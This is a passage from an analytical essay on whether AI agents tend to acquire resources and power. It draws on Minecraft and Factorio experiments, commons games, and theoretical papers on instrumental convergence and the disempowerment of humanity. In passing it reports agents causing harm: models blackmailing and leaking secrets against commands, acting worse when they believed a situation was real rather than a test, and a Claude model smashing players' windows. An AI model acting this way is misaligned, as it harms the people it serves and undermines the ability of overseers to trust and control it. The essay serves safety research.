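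Sabotage worked better in the second game, Dash & Dine, where teams grow crops, cook them using Minecraft's recipes and hand in the food. The most successful scripted team grew sweet berries and replaced potatoes and beetroots with berry bushes, which hurt the other team and gave the berry growers more of their own crop. It lost only to a team that replaced berry bushes with potatoes. Unlike breaking a rival's mushrooms in Mushroom War, which gains the saboteur nothing, taking over a plot provides more crops until the match ends.

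Schipper and colleagues also tested three language models, all now old, as the basis for a team that plans its own tactics. The results below average over both games, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Model | Points scored | Points denied to opponents | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.05 | 1.55 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.10 | 1.00 | 40% |
| o3-mini | 7.91 | 2.44 | 36% |

The model o3-mini did the most damage to its opponents but won the least. Its slow responses don't seem to explain this result, because by the researchers' formula they took up only about nine of the 120 seconds. The researchers concluded that it had focused on sabotage at the expense of its own score.

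This sabotage should not count as instrumental convergence, because the researchers defined success as the difference between the two teams' points, which made denying a point worth as much as earning one. Scarcity also had little to do with it, since they sped up plant growth in Dash & Dine so that teams could harvest the same farm several times. A more informative version would reward each team only for its own points, as in Gathering, and make the farmland scarce. Teams would then sabotage each other only if they worked out that they could grow more with less competition.

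### What players on shared servers make rules about

If Minecraft's materials were worth fighting over, the rules of amateur-run multiplayer servers should show it. Frey and Sumner (2019), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, analyzed 5,216 of these servers using data from 2014 to 2016. They sorted the servers' plugins, which are add-on programs that enforce rules automatically, by whether they address bad behavior such as vandalism, the limits of the server's hardware, or resources inside the game.

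Among the 1,837 servers with at least a small group of regular players, those meant for more players had more rules about behavior and hardware. Each additional hardware plugin was associated with a maximum population about 34 percent larger, and each additional behavior plugin with one about 6 percent larger. For plugins about in-game resources, the difference was about 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the larger servers, those with more hardware rules also tended to have more regular players.

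Servers with more players didn't clearly have more rules about materials, but they did have more rules about memory, processing power and people who wreck things. This fits a world with plenty of wood and iron. Memory was scarce, since the usual advice was to add a gigabyte for each extra player. One plugin, WorldBorder, limits the land available to players to save disk space.

The result doesn't show that players never fought over materials. Some servers used a plugin called Lockette to prevent theft from chests, and the count leaves out unwritten rules. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) describes a group of friends who installed no rules and instead told each other off in person. It also describes a server that protected its landscape by forbidding visitors to change anything, so a newcomer would gather nothing. The players were also people, many of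 them young, who could switch servers whenever they liked. AI agents without that option might have more reason to fight.

### Sharing something that can run out

A forest grows back only if enough of it is left standing. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses HarvestPatch, a successor to Gathering in which resources work the same way. Six players pick apples, which grow back faster when there are more unpicked apples nearby and not at all when there are none. The group does best if everyone holds back, but at any moment each player does better by picking more.

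*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with language models. In each of 20 rounds, every player chooses between a small and a large harvest from a common stock. When the stock is full, the small harvest is worth two points and the large one four. The stock grows back completely if everybody takes the small harvest, but it is permanently depleted if everybody takes the large one in the first round.

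One greedy player depletes a smaller share of the stock in a larger group. According to the game's growth formula, one greedy player in a group of four reduces the next round's stock to 84 percent of its full size, while one in a group of 64 reduces it only to 99 percent. The player immediately gains two points either way, but hardly notices the damage in the large group.

Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote strategies for this game, under instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. In a simulation, 512 users then tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction was earning more. Groups of four ended up 91 percent of the way from the worst possible total payoff to the best, while groups of 64 ended up 15 percent of the way. Public-spirited strategies made up 56 percent of the population with groups of four and 19 percent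 with groups of 64.

This shows what can happen when people keep whichever agent earns the most. It isn't evidence that language models are greedy by nature, because the researchers told the models what attitude to take. Even with no selfish players present, the strategies Gemini wrote under public-spirited instructions reached only about half of the possible score in groups of 64.

Willis and colleagues also mention a real case in which programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down. Each program was only gathering what its operator wanted, and the harm came from many of them using the same limited servers. An agent can do this kind of damage without planning to weaken a rival, but not in a solo Minecraft world, where no one else uses the forest.

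### Which way the solo world misleads

Solo Minecraft clearly understates conflict. The agents in Gathering attacked each other when apples were scarce and left each other alone when apples were very abundant, so the same kind of agent can look dangerous or harmless depending on the supply. Many of the resources in the argument about real-world acquisition, such as land, electricity and computer chips, are limited at any given time and already have other users.

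The effect on how much agents gather is harder to judge. Competition gives an agent reasons to collect early, keep a reserve and build defenses, but the presence of other agents also makes sharing and trade possible. On the six-log island, two players who each make a crafting table use more wood than they would if they shared one. If real agents can reach agreements and keep them, solo experiments may exaggerate how much each one would gather. The results for groups of four and 64 suggest that agents are more likely to keep limiting what they gather in small groups than in large ones, at least without rules to support this restraint.

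On balance, the solo world probably understates surplus gathering too, because abundance removes the most common reason to keep a reserve, the risk that the resource will run out. Nobody has measured this with Minecraft's recipes, but the experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could put two capable agents on an island, reward each one only for its own iron pickaxe, and vary the number of trees. They could count the attacks, the logs each agent takes beyond the four it needs, and the times one agent lets the other use its crafting table.

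## The absence of owners

A Minecraft player who digs iron out of an unclaimed hill harms no one. Outside the game, nearly everything useful already belongs to somebody, so a person who wants it has to buy it, ask for it or take it. An agent alone in a new Minecraft world never faces that choice, so an agent that would always ask first and one that would rob its neighbors would behave the same way there.

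Even when a Minecraft world has inhabitants, the game does little to mark what they own. An oak log in the wall of a house is the same kind of block as an oak log in a tree, and villagers don't respond when a player empties their chests. An agent has to infer ownership from clues such as a door or a row of crops, and it also needs a reason to care about ownership.

### A model made of regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when a powerful agent would leave people's part of the world alone. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At each time step, the agent divides its pool of resources among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource too, so the agent might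 need a furnace to turn ore into metal.

The agent's utility function gives each region's final state a number and adds up the numbers:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent chooses the possible plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's number is the same whatever happens there. An agent that is indifferent to a village doesn't want to hurt it, but its only reason to act there would be to get resources for use elsewhere.

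Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a cheap lunch if it returns everything the agent put in, plus something extra. If the plan requires nothing to begin with, it is a free lunch. Emptying an unguarded chest is a free lunch. Quarrying stone from a village wall is a cheap lunch (ignoring tool wear), because the player needs a pickaxe but keeps it.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region and could have a cheap lunch there without disturbing its best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one equally good plan takes resources from the region. This is a weak result, since another equally good plan might leave those resources alone. But if the region's resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, every best plan takes something from the region.

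They extend this result to an agent that does care about the region. Let Δu be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. Every best plan still takes something if:

(value elsewhere using the region's resources) − (best value elsewhere without them) > Δu

For example, if an agent values an intact village at 5 and a ruined one at 0, then Δu is 5. If the village's stone would add 6 to the agent's utility elsewhere, the agent is certain to take something. The theorem implies only that the agent acts in the village at least once in a way that yields new resources, not that it ruins the village.

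Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world called the Bit Universe to show an agent stripping a region completely. Each region is a row of bits, each 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, weighted by region.

Suppose there are two regions of four bits. People live in the first, which reads 1011, and the agent's own region reads 0000. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to turn the other two into 1s. If it gives the people's region a weight of zero, it burns all four bits there, so its own region ends up as 1111 and the people's region as XXXX.

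Now suppose that each 1 in the people's region counts twice as much as a 1 at home. The agent spares the three 1s, burns one of its own bits and uses the energy to change the people's 0 into a 1. This is good for the people only if they wanted a 1 there. The agent burns their region when its weight is zero, but a high weight leads the agent to rearrange the region to suit its own goal.

This model has no owners. Nobody in the people's region can object, bargain or fight, so a village differs from an empty hill only in how much the agent values it and how easily the agent can take its resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can include other agents only if the main agent has some way to predict how its actions will turn out around them.

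### Why a nearby forest may not protect a village

An agent may have reason to take from the village even with a forest next door. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point in reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who they say has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. They reply that an agent could use the resources elsewhere and take ours as well, and that it would have reason to strip the Earth if it gained more resources than it used up in doing so. They estimate that a square meter of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that living matter holds another hundred million joules per square meter on average.

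Their reply depends on the model's agent acting in every region at every time step, so that robbing the village never takes time away from gathering in the forest. A Minecraft player can be in only one place at a time. If the nearest tree is 20 blocks away and the village is 500, going to the village for wood wastes time, so the forest does protect the village. An AI system that could run thousands of copies of itself would be more like the model's agent. A solo Minecraft agent may therefore leave a village alone because of the travel time, which wouldn't restrain such a system.

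### Buying, stealing and the cost of resistance

Mark Waser argued that trade and cooperation are also convergent goals, so intelligent systems will have to behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that in their model, an indifferent agent trades only when trading is the best way to get what it needs.

Suppose a player needs ten iron ingots, which would take 20 minutes to mine. A neighbor has ten in a chest and will trade them for food that takes eight minutes to grow. Stealing them takes one minute, so a player with no scruples steals. But if the neighbor guards the chest, half of all thieves die and have to mine the iron instead. Stealing then takes 11 minutes on average, so trading is faster. If better armor cuts the risk of dying to 10 percent, the average falls to three minutes, and stealing is again the fastest option.

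The prospect of future business also protects the neighbor. Suppose the neighbor would sell ten ingots a day for ten days but would never sell to a thief. Stealing the first batch saves seven minutes, but mining the other nine takes an extra 108 minutes. This protection disappears if the player is strong enough to come back and steal every day. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly think it is reasonable to expect trade with an AI only while it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

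The lack of owners can therefore mean that Minecraft understates the harm an agent would do in the real world, or overstates how much it would acquire. Gathering resources freely harms no one in an empty world but could do damage where people own things. An empty world also has no prices, locks or police. An agent of ordinary strength that clears a whole hillside because the stone is free might buy only a few blocks if it had to pay. The overstatement is smaller for an agent that can avoid paying.

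### Keeping options open and taking from humanity

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts that agents indifferent to people would treat them badly but finds this unsurprising. Thorstad's example is grinding coffee beans every morning with little concern for their welfare. The harder case is an agent that does care about people. In the Bit Universe, the designers presumably set the weight on the human region and would have strong reason to set it high. Resources would then tend to flow into that region. Designers could also limit how much utility an agent can gain, or tell it to ignore any act that people would probably judge catastrophic.

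A high weight wouldn't be enough, because the agent in the Bit Universe also rearranges what it values. An agent that valued a village by its number of houses might build over the farms. A rule against touching other people's things would be more useful, but somebody would have to work out how to give the agent that rule and ensure it keeps following it.

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad turns to the argument from keeping options open. If agents tend to preserve their options, as Turner's theorems suggest, one might infer that they will take all the resources they can, both to have more choices and to stop people from using those resources to limit them. Thorstad has several objections to this step:

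- Disempowering people can itself close off options, a point Thorstad takes from Gallow, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. A player who destroys a village can no longer trade with its toolsmith.
- A tendency to keep options open is not a tendency to make them as secure as possible. A player may want to go on trading with the toolsmith without locking the toolsmith in a cell.
- An agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake.

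Thorstad also doubts that counting an agent's options reveals much about its behavior. Thorstad's example replaces the single switched-off state in Turner's argument with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can't return. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner's theorem implies that going there is the better choice under most goals. Either designers could easily make dangerous agents harmless this way, or a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike and would not be drawn in by their number. A Minecraft room with a million possible arrangements of colored wool also offers many options, but a player who wants a diamond has no reason to enter it.

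The strongest reply relies on the inequality in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's last theorem, not on options. It implies that an agent will take from people whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds its concern for them, even if it has no interest in power. If its goal is open-ended, the possible gain can keep growing while its concern stays the same. Losing people as trading partners matters to such an agent only if they offer something it can't get by itself with fewer resources.

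People can also lose almost everything without any single decision being catastrophic. If an agent repeatedly takes 1 percent of what people have left, each time for a gain that seems to justify it, they have 37 percent of what they started with after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500.

Thorstad expects advanced systems to understand why this would be wrong, and points out that even GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. But an agent can understand a rule and still break it. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models with harmless business goals sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets, often against direct commands. Anthropic has also found what it calls recklessness in its Claude models' actions on real computer systems.

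These cases weaken the appeal to moral understanding, but they are far from the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad is right that a preference for keeping options open doesn't lead there by itself. The reply must also assume that an agent is strong enough to take what it wants, and that it will set aside its concern for people when the gain is large enough. A game can't test the first assumption, but it can test the second on a small scale by making something useful belong to someone else.

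### Villages that agents must not harm

The BASALT competitions, held in 2021 and 2022, put agents in Minecraft villages and instructed them not to damage the villages. The four main tasks had no reward functions: finding a cave, making a waterfall and photographing it, building an animal pen in a village, and building a village house in the local style. Human judges watched videos of two agents at a time and chose the better agent. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the competition's aim was to help people build AI systems that do what their designers intend, even when nobody can state the intention precisely.

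Rohin Shah, one of the organizers, connected this aim to instrumental convergence in a summary of the project. Shah described the concern that AI systems treat badly specified goals as certain and so pursue harmful subgoals. The organizers chose Minecraft partly because an agent there could be pursuing many different goals. Shah hoped that agents could eventually join public servers and follow the players' customs.

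MineRL's official instructions for the animal pen task include "Do not harm villagers or existing village structures in the process." In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) count taking animals from existing pens as harming the village, along with attacking villagers and damaging houses or farms. The agent has to pen at least two animals of the same kind, so stealing a pair from a villager's pen would be a shortcut. This is one of the few Minecraft tests in which an agent could meet its goal by taking from others.

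It tests little else about resources, because the agent starts with 64 fences. The organizers also provided the building materials in the house task. If they had not supplied fences, the agent would have had to choose between pulling up the village's own fences nearby and walking to a tree for wood.

Agents in 2022 were far worse than people at both village tasks. The scores below are based on how often judges preferred each player over others.

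| Player | Animal pen | Village house |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.46 and 2.52 | 2.34 and 2.28 |
| GoUp, the winning team's agent | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Organizers' agent, trained to copy people | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Agent acting at random | −1.14 | −1.16 |

The judges also answered separate questions, including which player did less harm. *BEDD* (2023), a second paper by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, suggests checking that the random agent does badly on every question except the one about harm. An agent without the skill to catch a chicken can't steal one, so causing no harm may only show incompetence.

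A more capable agent's good behavior could also come from imitation. The organizers collected more than 2,700 recordings of people attempting the animal pen task, and their own agent learned by copying such recordings. If an agent trained this way left villagers' animals alone, it might only be copying people who did the same. The same problem arose with the VPT model's tree chopping.

Training without owners could cause the opposite problem. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then deforested other environments by chopping too fast. Similarly, an agent trained only in worlds without owners would have had no chance to learn the difference between wild trees and trees that belong to someone.

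### A boundary around the diamonds

In 2025, Michael Andrzejewski described a test that used a boundary instead of the village. A language model had to put as many diamonds as possible into an area 100 blocks wide, 100 long and 320 high, without affecting anything outside it. The agent acted by typing game commands, mainly /fill, which turns a box of up to 32,768 blocks into any material. Filling the whole area takes about 100 of these commands.

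At first, the agent also spawned chests of diamonds and put diamonds on creatures. Some of these commands affected things outside the area, and some crashed the game. Andrzejewski then told the agent to use only /fill, which mostly solved those problems but revealed another. The agent made diamond blocks for its first five to ten actions, switched to diamond ore around the 14th action, and filled an area with gold ore on the 22nd. Over the next 20 actions, it moved on to what looked like a castle of gold, glass and other materials.

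The agent could see its original instructions and its last ten actions. Andrzejewski suspects that a single odd choice, such as picking ore instead of a solid block, stayed in this record long enough to make further odd choices more likely. The solution was a second language model with no memory of earlier steps, which regularly checked the agent's actions and reminded it of the goal. The agent failed all five attempts without this checker, but succeeded in all five attempts with it and left the surroundings untouched.

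Five attempts is a small sample, since an agent that succeeds only 55 percent of the time would succeed five times in a row about once in 20. The agent also improved mainly at staying on task, because the earlier runs failed when it stopped pursuing diamonds.

The test is even weaker evidence about whether an agent would take what belongs to others. The agent could create diamond blocks by command, so it didn't need to gather anything, and nothing beyond the boundary would have helped it. It trespassed early on because its commands reached farther than it had accounted for. To test restraint, an experimenter would have to remove the commands, make the agent mine its diamonds, and put a neighbor's full chest just outside the boundary, so that the agent had something to gain by crossing it.

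### The tree house

Yonatan Cale, who has proposed using Minecraft to test whether AI systems respect what people care about, describes a player who asked an AI agent for wood. The agent cut down the player's wooden tree house. Cale mentions this in passing, without naming the model or describing the setup, so the anecdote is better as an illustration than as evidence.

In *AI trying to play Minecraft*, the forum user Micael reposted a more detailed account of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The account came from repligate, an X user who had played with the model on a shared server. When players asked for gold, the model gathered it very effectively but left holes in the landscape that repligate often fell into. It sometimes brought things back to a chest in the players' house, always smashing the windows to get in instead of using the door. When somebody asked it to protect repligate, it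 tried to wall repligate in with blocks. A second model on the server, Claude Opus, did no such damage, but it often forgot to do anything in the game.

Sonnet behaved much like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's indifferent agent. The windows were in the way, and the request for gold gave it no reason to value them. The tree house would fit the same pattern. It also shows that taking doesn't require gathering a surplus, since an agent could collect exactly as much wood as the player wanted and still take it from the wrong place.

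One reply to Cale was that the interface might be to blame, because the agents people were using could act on things they couldn't see. For example, one command told the program to mine wood without the model first having to locate any. Sonnet's players used Mindcraft, which lets language models control the game through text commands, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude was given access to Minecraft and it built a mansion*. If a program goes to the nearest log, the model may have no information that the log was part of a house. The person who replied expected fewer such accidents if models used the same screen and controls as people.

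That explanation fits the tree house well but the windows less well, at least if the model could have noticed them. According to repligate, it wrote critical notes about its own performance and changed its strategy when something wasn't working. Nobody seems to have told it that broken windows counted as a failure. A simple way to distinguish between the two explanations would be to show an agent the tree house, tell it who lives there, and ask it for wood when the nearest wild tree is a minute's walk away.

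Under Cale's broader proposal, developers would train an agent to be very good at Minecraft using only objective goals, such as filling a chest with gold or killing the dragon. They would also train it to respect people's wishes, but with no examples from Minecraft. Then people would play alongside it and see whether the game was still fun. If the agent collected gold by wrecking everything else, that would suggest its training in human values hadn't carried over to a new setting.

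Cale doesn't think a boundary like the one around the diamonds is a good enough test, because staying inside it is just another rule of the game, like avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man. The agent should have to work out for itself what people would mind losing.

Another commenter warned that language models know Minecraft is a game. Players sometimes wreck each other's buildings for fun, and a model that joins in might behave differently with real property. Cale answered that people expect an assistant to be helpful in a game too. Knowing it is in a game could also make a model look better than it is. In one experiment in *Agentic misalignment*, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real.

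Cale also objected that language models have probably read plenty about good and bad manners in Minecraft, so the setting isn't really new to them. One reply was that the test would still be useful, because a model that behaves badly in a familiar setting would probably do worse in an unfamiliar one. By that reasoning, wrecking a tree house should be stronger evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere than leaving it intact, provided that the model could see it was a tree house.

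## Short episodes and investment in tools

Dreamer's developers reset its world after at most 30 minutes, and each time the agent lost everything it was carrying. A stockpile is worth building only if there is time to use it. The same is true of a better tool, which takes time to make and saves time later. So before interpreting the lack of hoarding in Minecraft, we need to know how much investment could be worthwhile in such a short episode.

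### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose a tool takes c seconds to get and cuts the time per block from t₁ to t₂. Mining N blocks takes N × t₁ seconds without the tool and c + N × t₂ seconds with it, so the tool breaks even at:

N = c / (t₁ − t₂)

A block of stone takes 1.15 seconds to break with a wooden pickaxe, 0.6 with a stone one, 0.4 with an iron one and 0.3 with a diamond one, according to a table from the Minecraft Wiki reproduced on a Rowan University web page, *I DO NOT OWN ANY OF THE TABLE*. These figures match the game's formula, in which the time in seconds to break a block with the right tool is 1.5 times the block's hardness, divided by the tool's speed. Stone has a hardness of 1.5, and wooden, stone and iron pickaxes have speeds of 2, 4 and 6. That gives 1.125, 0.5625 and 0.375 seconds, which the game rounds up to the next twentieth of a second. The game also pauses for 0.3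 seconds between blocks, according to Ronlab Wiki's *Instant mining*, but the pause is the same for all these pickaxes and so doesn't affect the break-even point.

The time needed to make each tool is harder to determine. Baker and colleagues timed skilled players starting in new worlds. The median player needed about 70 seconds to make wooden tools and another 70 to make stone ones. Only 57 percent made an iron pickaxe within ten minutes, and fewer than half made a diamond pickaxe within 20. The table combines these times with the Minecraft Wiki's figures for how many blocks each pickaxe can break.

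| Upgrade | Time saved per block of stone | Cost | Blocks to break even | Blocks before it wears out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands to wooden pickaxe | 6.35 s | 70 s | 11 | 60 |
| Wooden to stone | 0.55 s | 70 s | 127 | 132 |
| Stone to iron | 0.2 s | up to 460 s | up to 2,300 | 251 |
| Iron to diamond | 0.1 s | over 600 s | over 6,000 | 1,562 |

A player digging nonstop with a stone pickaxe can break 2,000 blocks in half an hour, which is long enough to recover the time spent on the first two upgrades. An iron pickaxe wears out long before it saves as much time as it took to get. Over its life it saves 50 seconds of digging, plus perhaps 20 seconds that the player would have spent replacing worn-out stone pickaxes. A diamond pickaxe saves 156 seconds over its life, but players often spend more than eight minutes just looking for a diamond after they have an iron pickaxe.

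These times include finding the materials, so they are much shorter when everything is nearby. A player in a tunnel with a crafting table and two sticks can make a stone pickaxe in about ten seconds, and the pickaxe then saves that much time over 18 blocks. If there is iron ore in the tunnel wall, an iron pickaxe might take 45 seconds to make, mostly spent waiting for the furnace. It would save that much time over 225 blocks, shortly before it wore out.

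Whether an upgrade is worthwhile also depends on how much stone the goal takes. A stone pickaxe would save only 4.4 seconds in mining the eight cobblestone for a furnace, which is less time than the pickaxe takes to make. It would save 110 seconds in digging a tunnel 100 blocks long and two high.

### Tools an agent has to make anyway

In Minecraft, an agent needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. It would have to make these tools even if they were slower than the ones they replaced and the game ended as soon as it picked up the iron or diamond. Most of the tool-making that researchers have recorded in Minecraft is of this kind, so it shows that agents can follow a chain of requirements, but not that they invest in tools.

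To test whether an agent invests in tools, researchers need a tool that the agent could do without. Coal would make a good test, because a wooden pickaxe can mine it in 2.25 seconds per block and a stone one in 1.15. If upgrading takes ten seconds, it saves time overall from the tenth block. Researchers could give an agent a wooden pickaxe, two sticks and a crafting table, then ask for five pieces of coal in some games and 50 in others. An agent that compares the time spent upgrading with the time saved would upgrade only for the larger order. One that has learned from human video might upgrade every time, because that is what players do next.

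Some training setups, including Dreamer's, would spoil this test by making blocks break faster. Hafner and colleagues adopted the block-breaking setting of an earlier OpenAI project. If blocks broke ten times as fast, a stone pickaxe would save only about a twentieth of a second on each block of stone, and even one that was quick to make would have to mine more than 100 blocks to recover the time spent making it. Dreamer could also craft with single commands instead of dragging items around a menu, which made tools quicker to make. But if every block broke instantly, a faster pickaxe would save no time, however quickly it could be made.

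### How far ahead the agents look

Because of the discount factor γ, an agent in a 30-minute episode doesn't care about all 30 minutes equally. An agent that earns one point at every step forever has a discounted total of:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

This sum is called the effective horizon. An agent with a γ of 0.997 values one point per step forever as much as 333 points received immediately. The weight it gives a reward declines gradually with delay, to about 37 percent of full weight at 333 steps and 5 percent at about 1,000 steps.

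Hafner and colleagues list this "discount horizon" of 333 steps, about 17 seconds at 20 steps per second, among Dreamer's settings. When Baker and colleagues trained VPT with rewards, they used a γ of 0.999, which gave it a horizon of 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that Dreamer 4, a successor that learns only from recorded play, used the same γ as Dreamer, 0.997.

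These numbers can be turned into a rule for investing. Suppose an agent earns one point per block, can mine for as long as it likes, and has an effective horizon of H seconds. Without the tool, its discounted total is H / t₁. With the tool it is H / t₂, multiplied by e^(−c/H) because all the points arrive c seconds later. The tool is worth getting if:

c < H × ln(t₁ / t₂)

The pause between blocks does matter here, so the times for wooden, stone and iron pickaxes become 1.45, 0.9 and 0.7 seconds. The last two columns of the table show the longest an agent should be willing to spend on each upgrade, using the ordinary breaking times and ignoring wear.

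| Agent | Discount factor | Effective horizon | Episode length | Wooden to stone | Stone to iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with rewards (2022) | 0.999 | 50 s | 10 min | 24 s | 13 s |
| Dreamer (2023) | 0.997 | 17 s | 30 min | 8 s | 4 s |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 0.997 | 17 s | 60 min (in tests) | 8 s | 4 s |

With no discounting, an agent in a 30-minute episode should be willing to spend more than 11 minutes on a stone pickaxe. Dreamer's discount factor cuts that to eight seconds, which isn't long enough to make one even for a player who already has the sticks and the crafting table. The discount factor therefore limits investment far more than episode length does. Doubling the episode to an hour, as in the tests of Dreamer 4, would make almost no difference.

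The developers of these agents rewarded them for making pickaxes, rather than giving them a point per block, which is one reason the agents made any. The calculation also assumes that the agent could earn other rewards while making tools. If its only reward were for a diamond, it would prefer a 15-minute plan to a 16-minute one at any discount factor below 1. But at Dreamer's γ, a reward that far away would count for too little to learn from.

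A short memory can make a reserve useless too. Dreamer 4's world model retains only the last 9.6 seconds of play. An agent that put spare wood in a chest would soon lose any record of where it was, unless the chest was still in sight. Dreamer 4 also followed a fixed sequence of prompts that named each intermediate task needed to get diamonds, so it had little to plan. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of its hour-long test episodes and found diamonds in 0.7 percent.

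Leftovers could be more useful in the OpenAI project whose block-breaking setting Dreamer used. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) asked an agent for one of 107 items at a time and allowed it five minutes for each. The agent then got a new request in the same world, so spare planks from one task could help with the next. When a 30-minute episode ended, the agent had a 50 percent chance of keeping its inventory. The researchers found that this sped up learning slightly, because the agent didn't always have to start from nothing. In most versions, the agent also earned a bonus for extra copies of an item, with each copy worth half as much as the one before. The setting would otherwise be good for measuring surplus gathering, but the agent could have collected a spare log as a reserve or just for the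 points.

### Why the theorems need patient agents

Turner's power-seeking theorems are strongest as γ approaches 1 because more options help only an agent that cares about what happens after it reaches them. Suppose an agent can settle where it is or walk k steps without reward to a place where it can choose among three spots. With random rewards like those in the POWER example, settling gives an average reward of 1/2 per step, while the best of the three spots gives 3/4. Averaged over goals, the walk is worth taking if γ^k is greater than 2/3.

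At Dreamer's discount factor, the agent should walk for at most seven seconds. The limit is 20 seconds at VPT's discount factor and 34 minutes at a γ of 0.99999. For a walk of any fixed length k, γ^k approaches 1 as γ does, so the discounting over the walk eventually becomes negligible and only the choice at the end matters. An agent trained with a 17-second horizon is therefore a poor test of a theorem about agents that weight all future times almost equally.

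In a longer game of Minecraft, a capable agent would probably invest more in tools and farms that are slow to replace or that keep producing resources, such as a diamond pickaxe or a tree farm. It wouldn't necessarily stockpile more wood, because a log would still take only seconds to replace.

### Capital that compounds

A pickaxe saves a fixed amount of time per block and then breaks. But much of what people and companies invest in compounds, because the returns can buy more of the same thing. Money invested at 5 percent a year grows to more than four times the original amount in 30 years if the returns are reinvested.

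The length of the game matters far more when investments compound. Suppose a machine makes one part per minute and building another machine takes 20 parts. A new machine needs 20 minutes to replace the parts used to build it, so an agent that wants as many parts as possible at the end should stop building machines 20 minutes before the game ends. In a ten-minute game, it should never build a second machine. In a 30-minute game, building machines for the first ten minutes leaves it with about 33 parts, compared with 30 if it keeps only one machine. This assumes it can build fractions of a machine. In a two-hour game, it ends up with almost 3,000 parts instead of 120.

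The agent and its goal are the same in all three games, but someone who watched only the ten-minute game would conclude that the agent doesn't try to get more than one machine.

Like real investments, Minecraft's tree farms can compound, but a half-hour episode leaves little time for this. In a real economy, an agent with an open-ended goal could reinvest for years, and would have reason to as long as its returns outpaced its discounting. With a yearly discount factor of 0.97 and a return of 5 percent, each reinvested dollar is worth 0.97 × 1.05, or about $1.02, to the agent today. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth less than 95 cents, so the agent should spend the dollar now.

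An agent also has to be good enough at investing to benefit from a long horizon. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 language models run a simulated startup for a year, starting with $200,000. Only three consistently finished with more than they started with. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million. The models had to keep the company profitable, so their accumulation wasn't instrumental convergence. But the other nine had a reason to build up capital and a simulated year to do it in, and still didn't manage it reliably. Stronger models have come out since.

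### Factorio, a game about growing a factory

Factorio is a computer game in which players begin by mining ore by hand and gradually build machines that mine, smelt and assemble for them. The machines can also make parts for more machines. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) turned the game into a test for language models, which play by writing short Python programs. They suggest using it for "rigorous empirical study of the instrumental convergence hypothesis", for example by measuring how agents balance acquiring resources, expanding their territory and defending it. They didn't run such a study.

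Hopkins and colleagues tested six models in two settings. In "lab-play", an agent received all the parts it needed and had to build a production line for one item, such as plastic bars. There were 24 of these tasks at first and 33 in the published version. For solid items, the line had to produce 16 units in 60 seconds without the agent intervening. In "open-play", agents started on a huge map and had 5,000 steps to build the largest factory they could. Their score was the total value of everything they produced.

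The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed seven of the 24 lab tasks. In open play, its median score was 293,206, compared with 54,998 for Llama 3.3 70B. It was also the only model that consistently spent resources on research, which unlocks better machines but produces nothing by itself. Around step 3,000 it began using electric mining drills unlocked by this research, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. A test that stopped at step 3,000 would have included the resources used for research but almost none of the benefit.

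Other models planned less far ahead. Gemini 2.0 Flash made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over 100 steps. The chests added to its score, as every item does in this game, but they didn't help the factory grow.

Open-play shows investment more clearly than Minecraft, because research is optional and its benefits come much later. It is weaker evidence of convergence, because the agents were told to build a big factory. To test convergence, researchers could give agents different limited goals, such as launching one rocket or exploring a large part of the map, and check whether they all built more mining and power capacity than their goals required.

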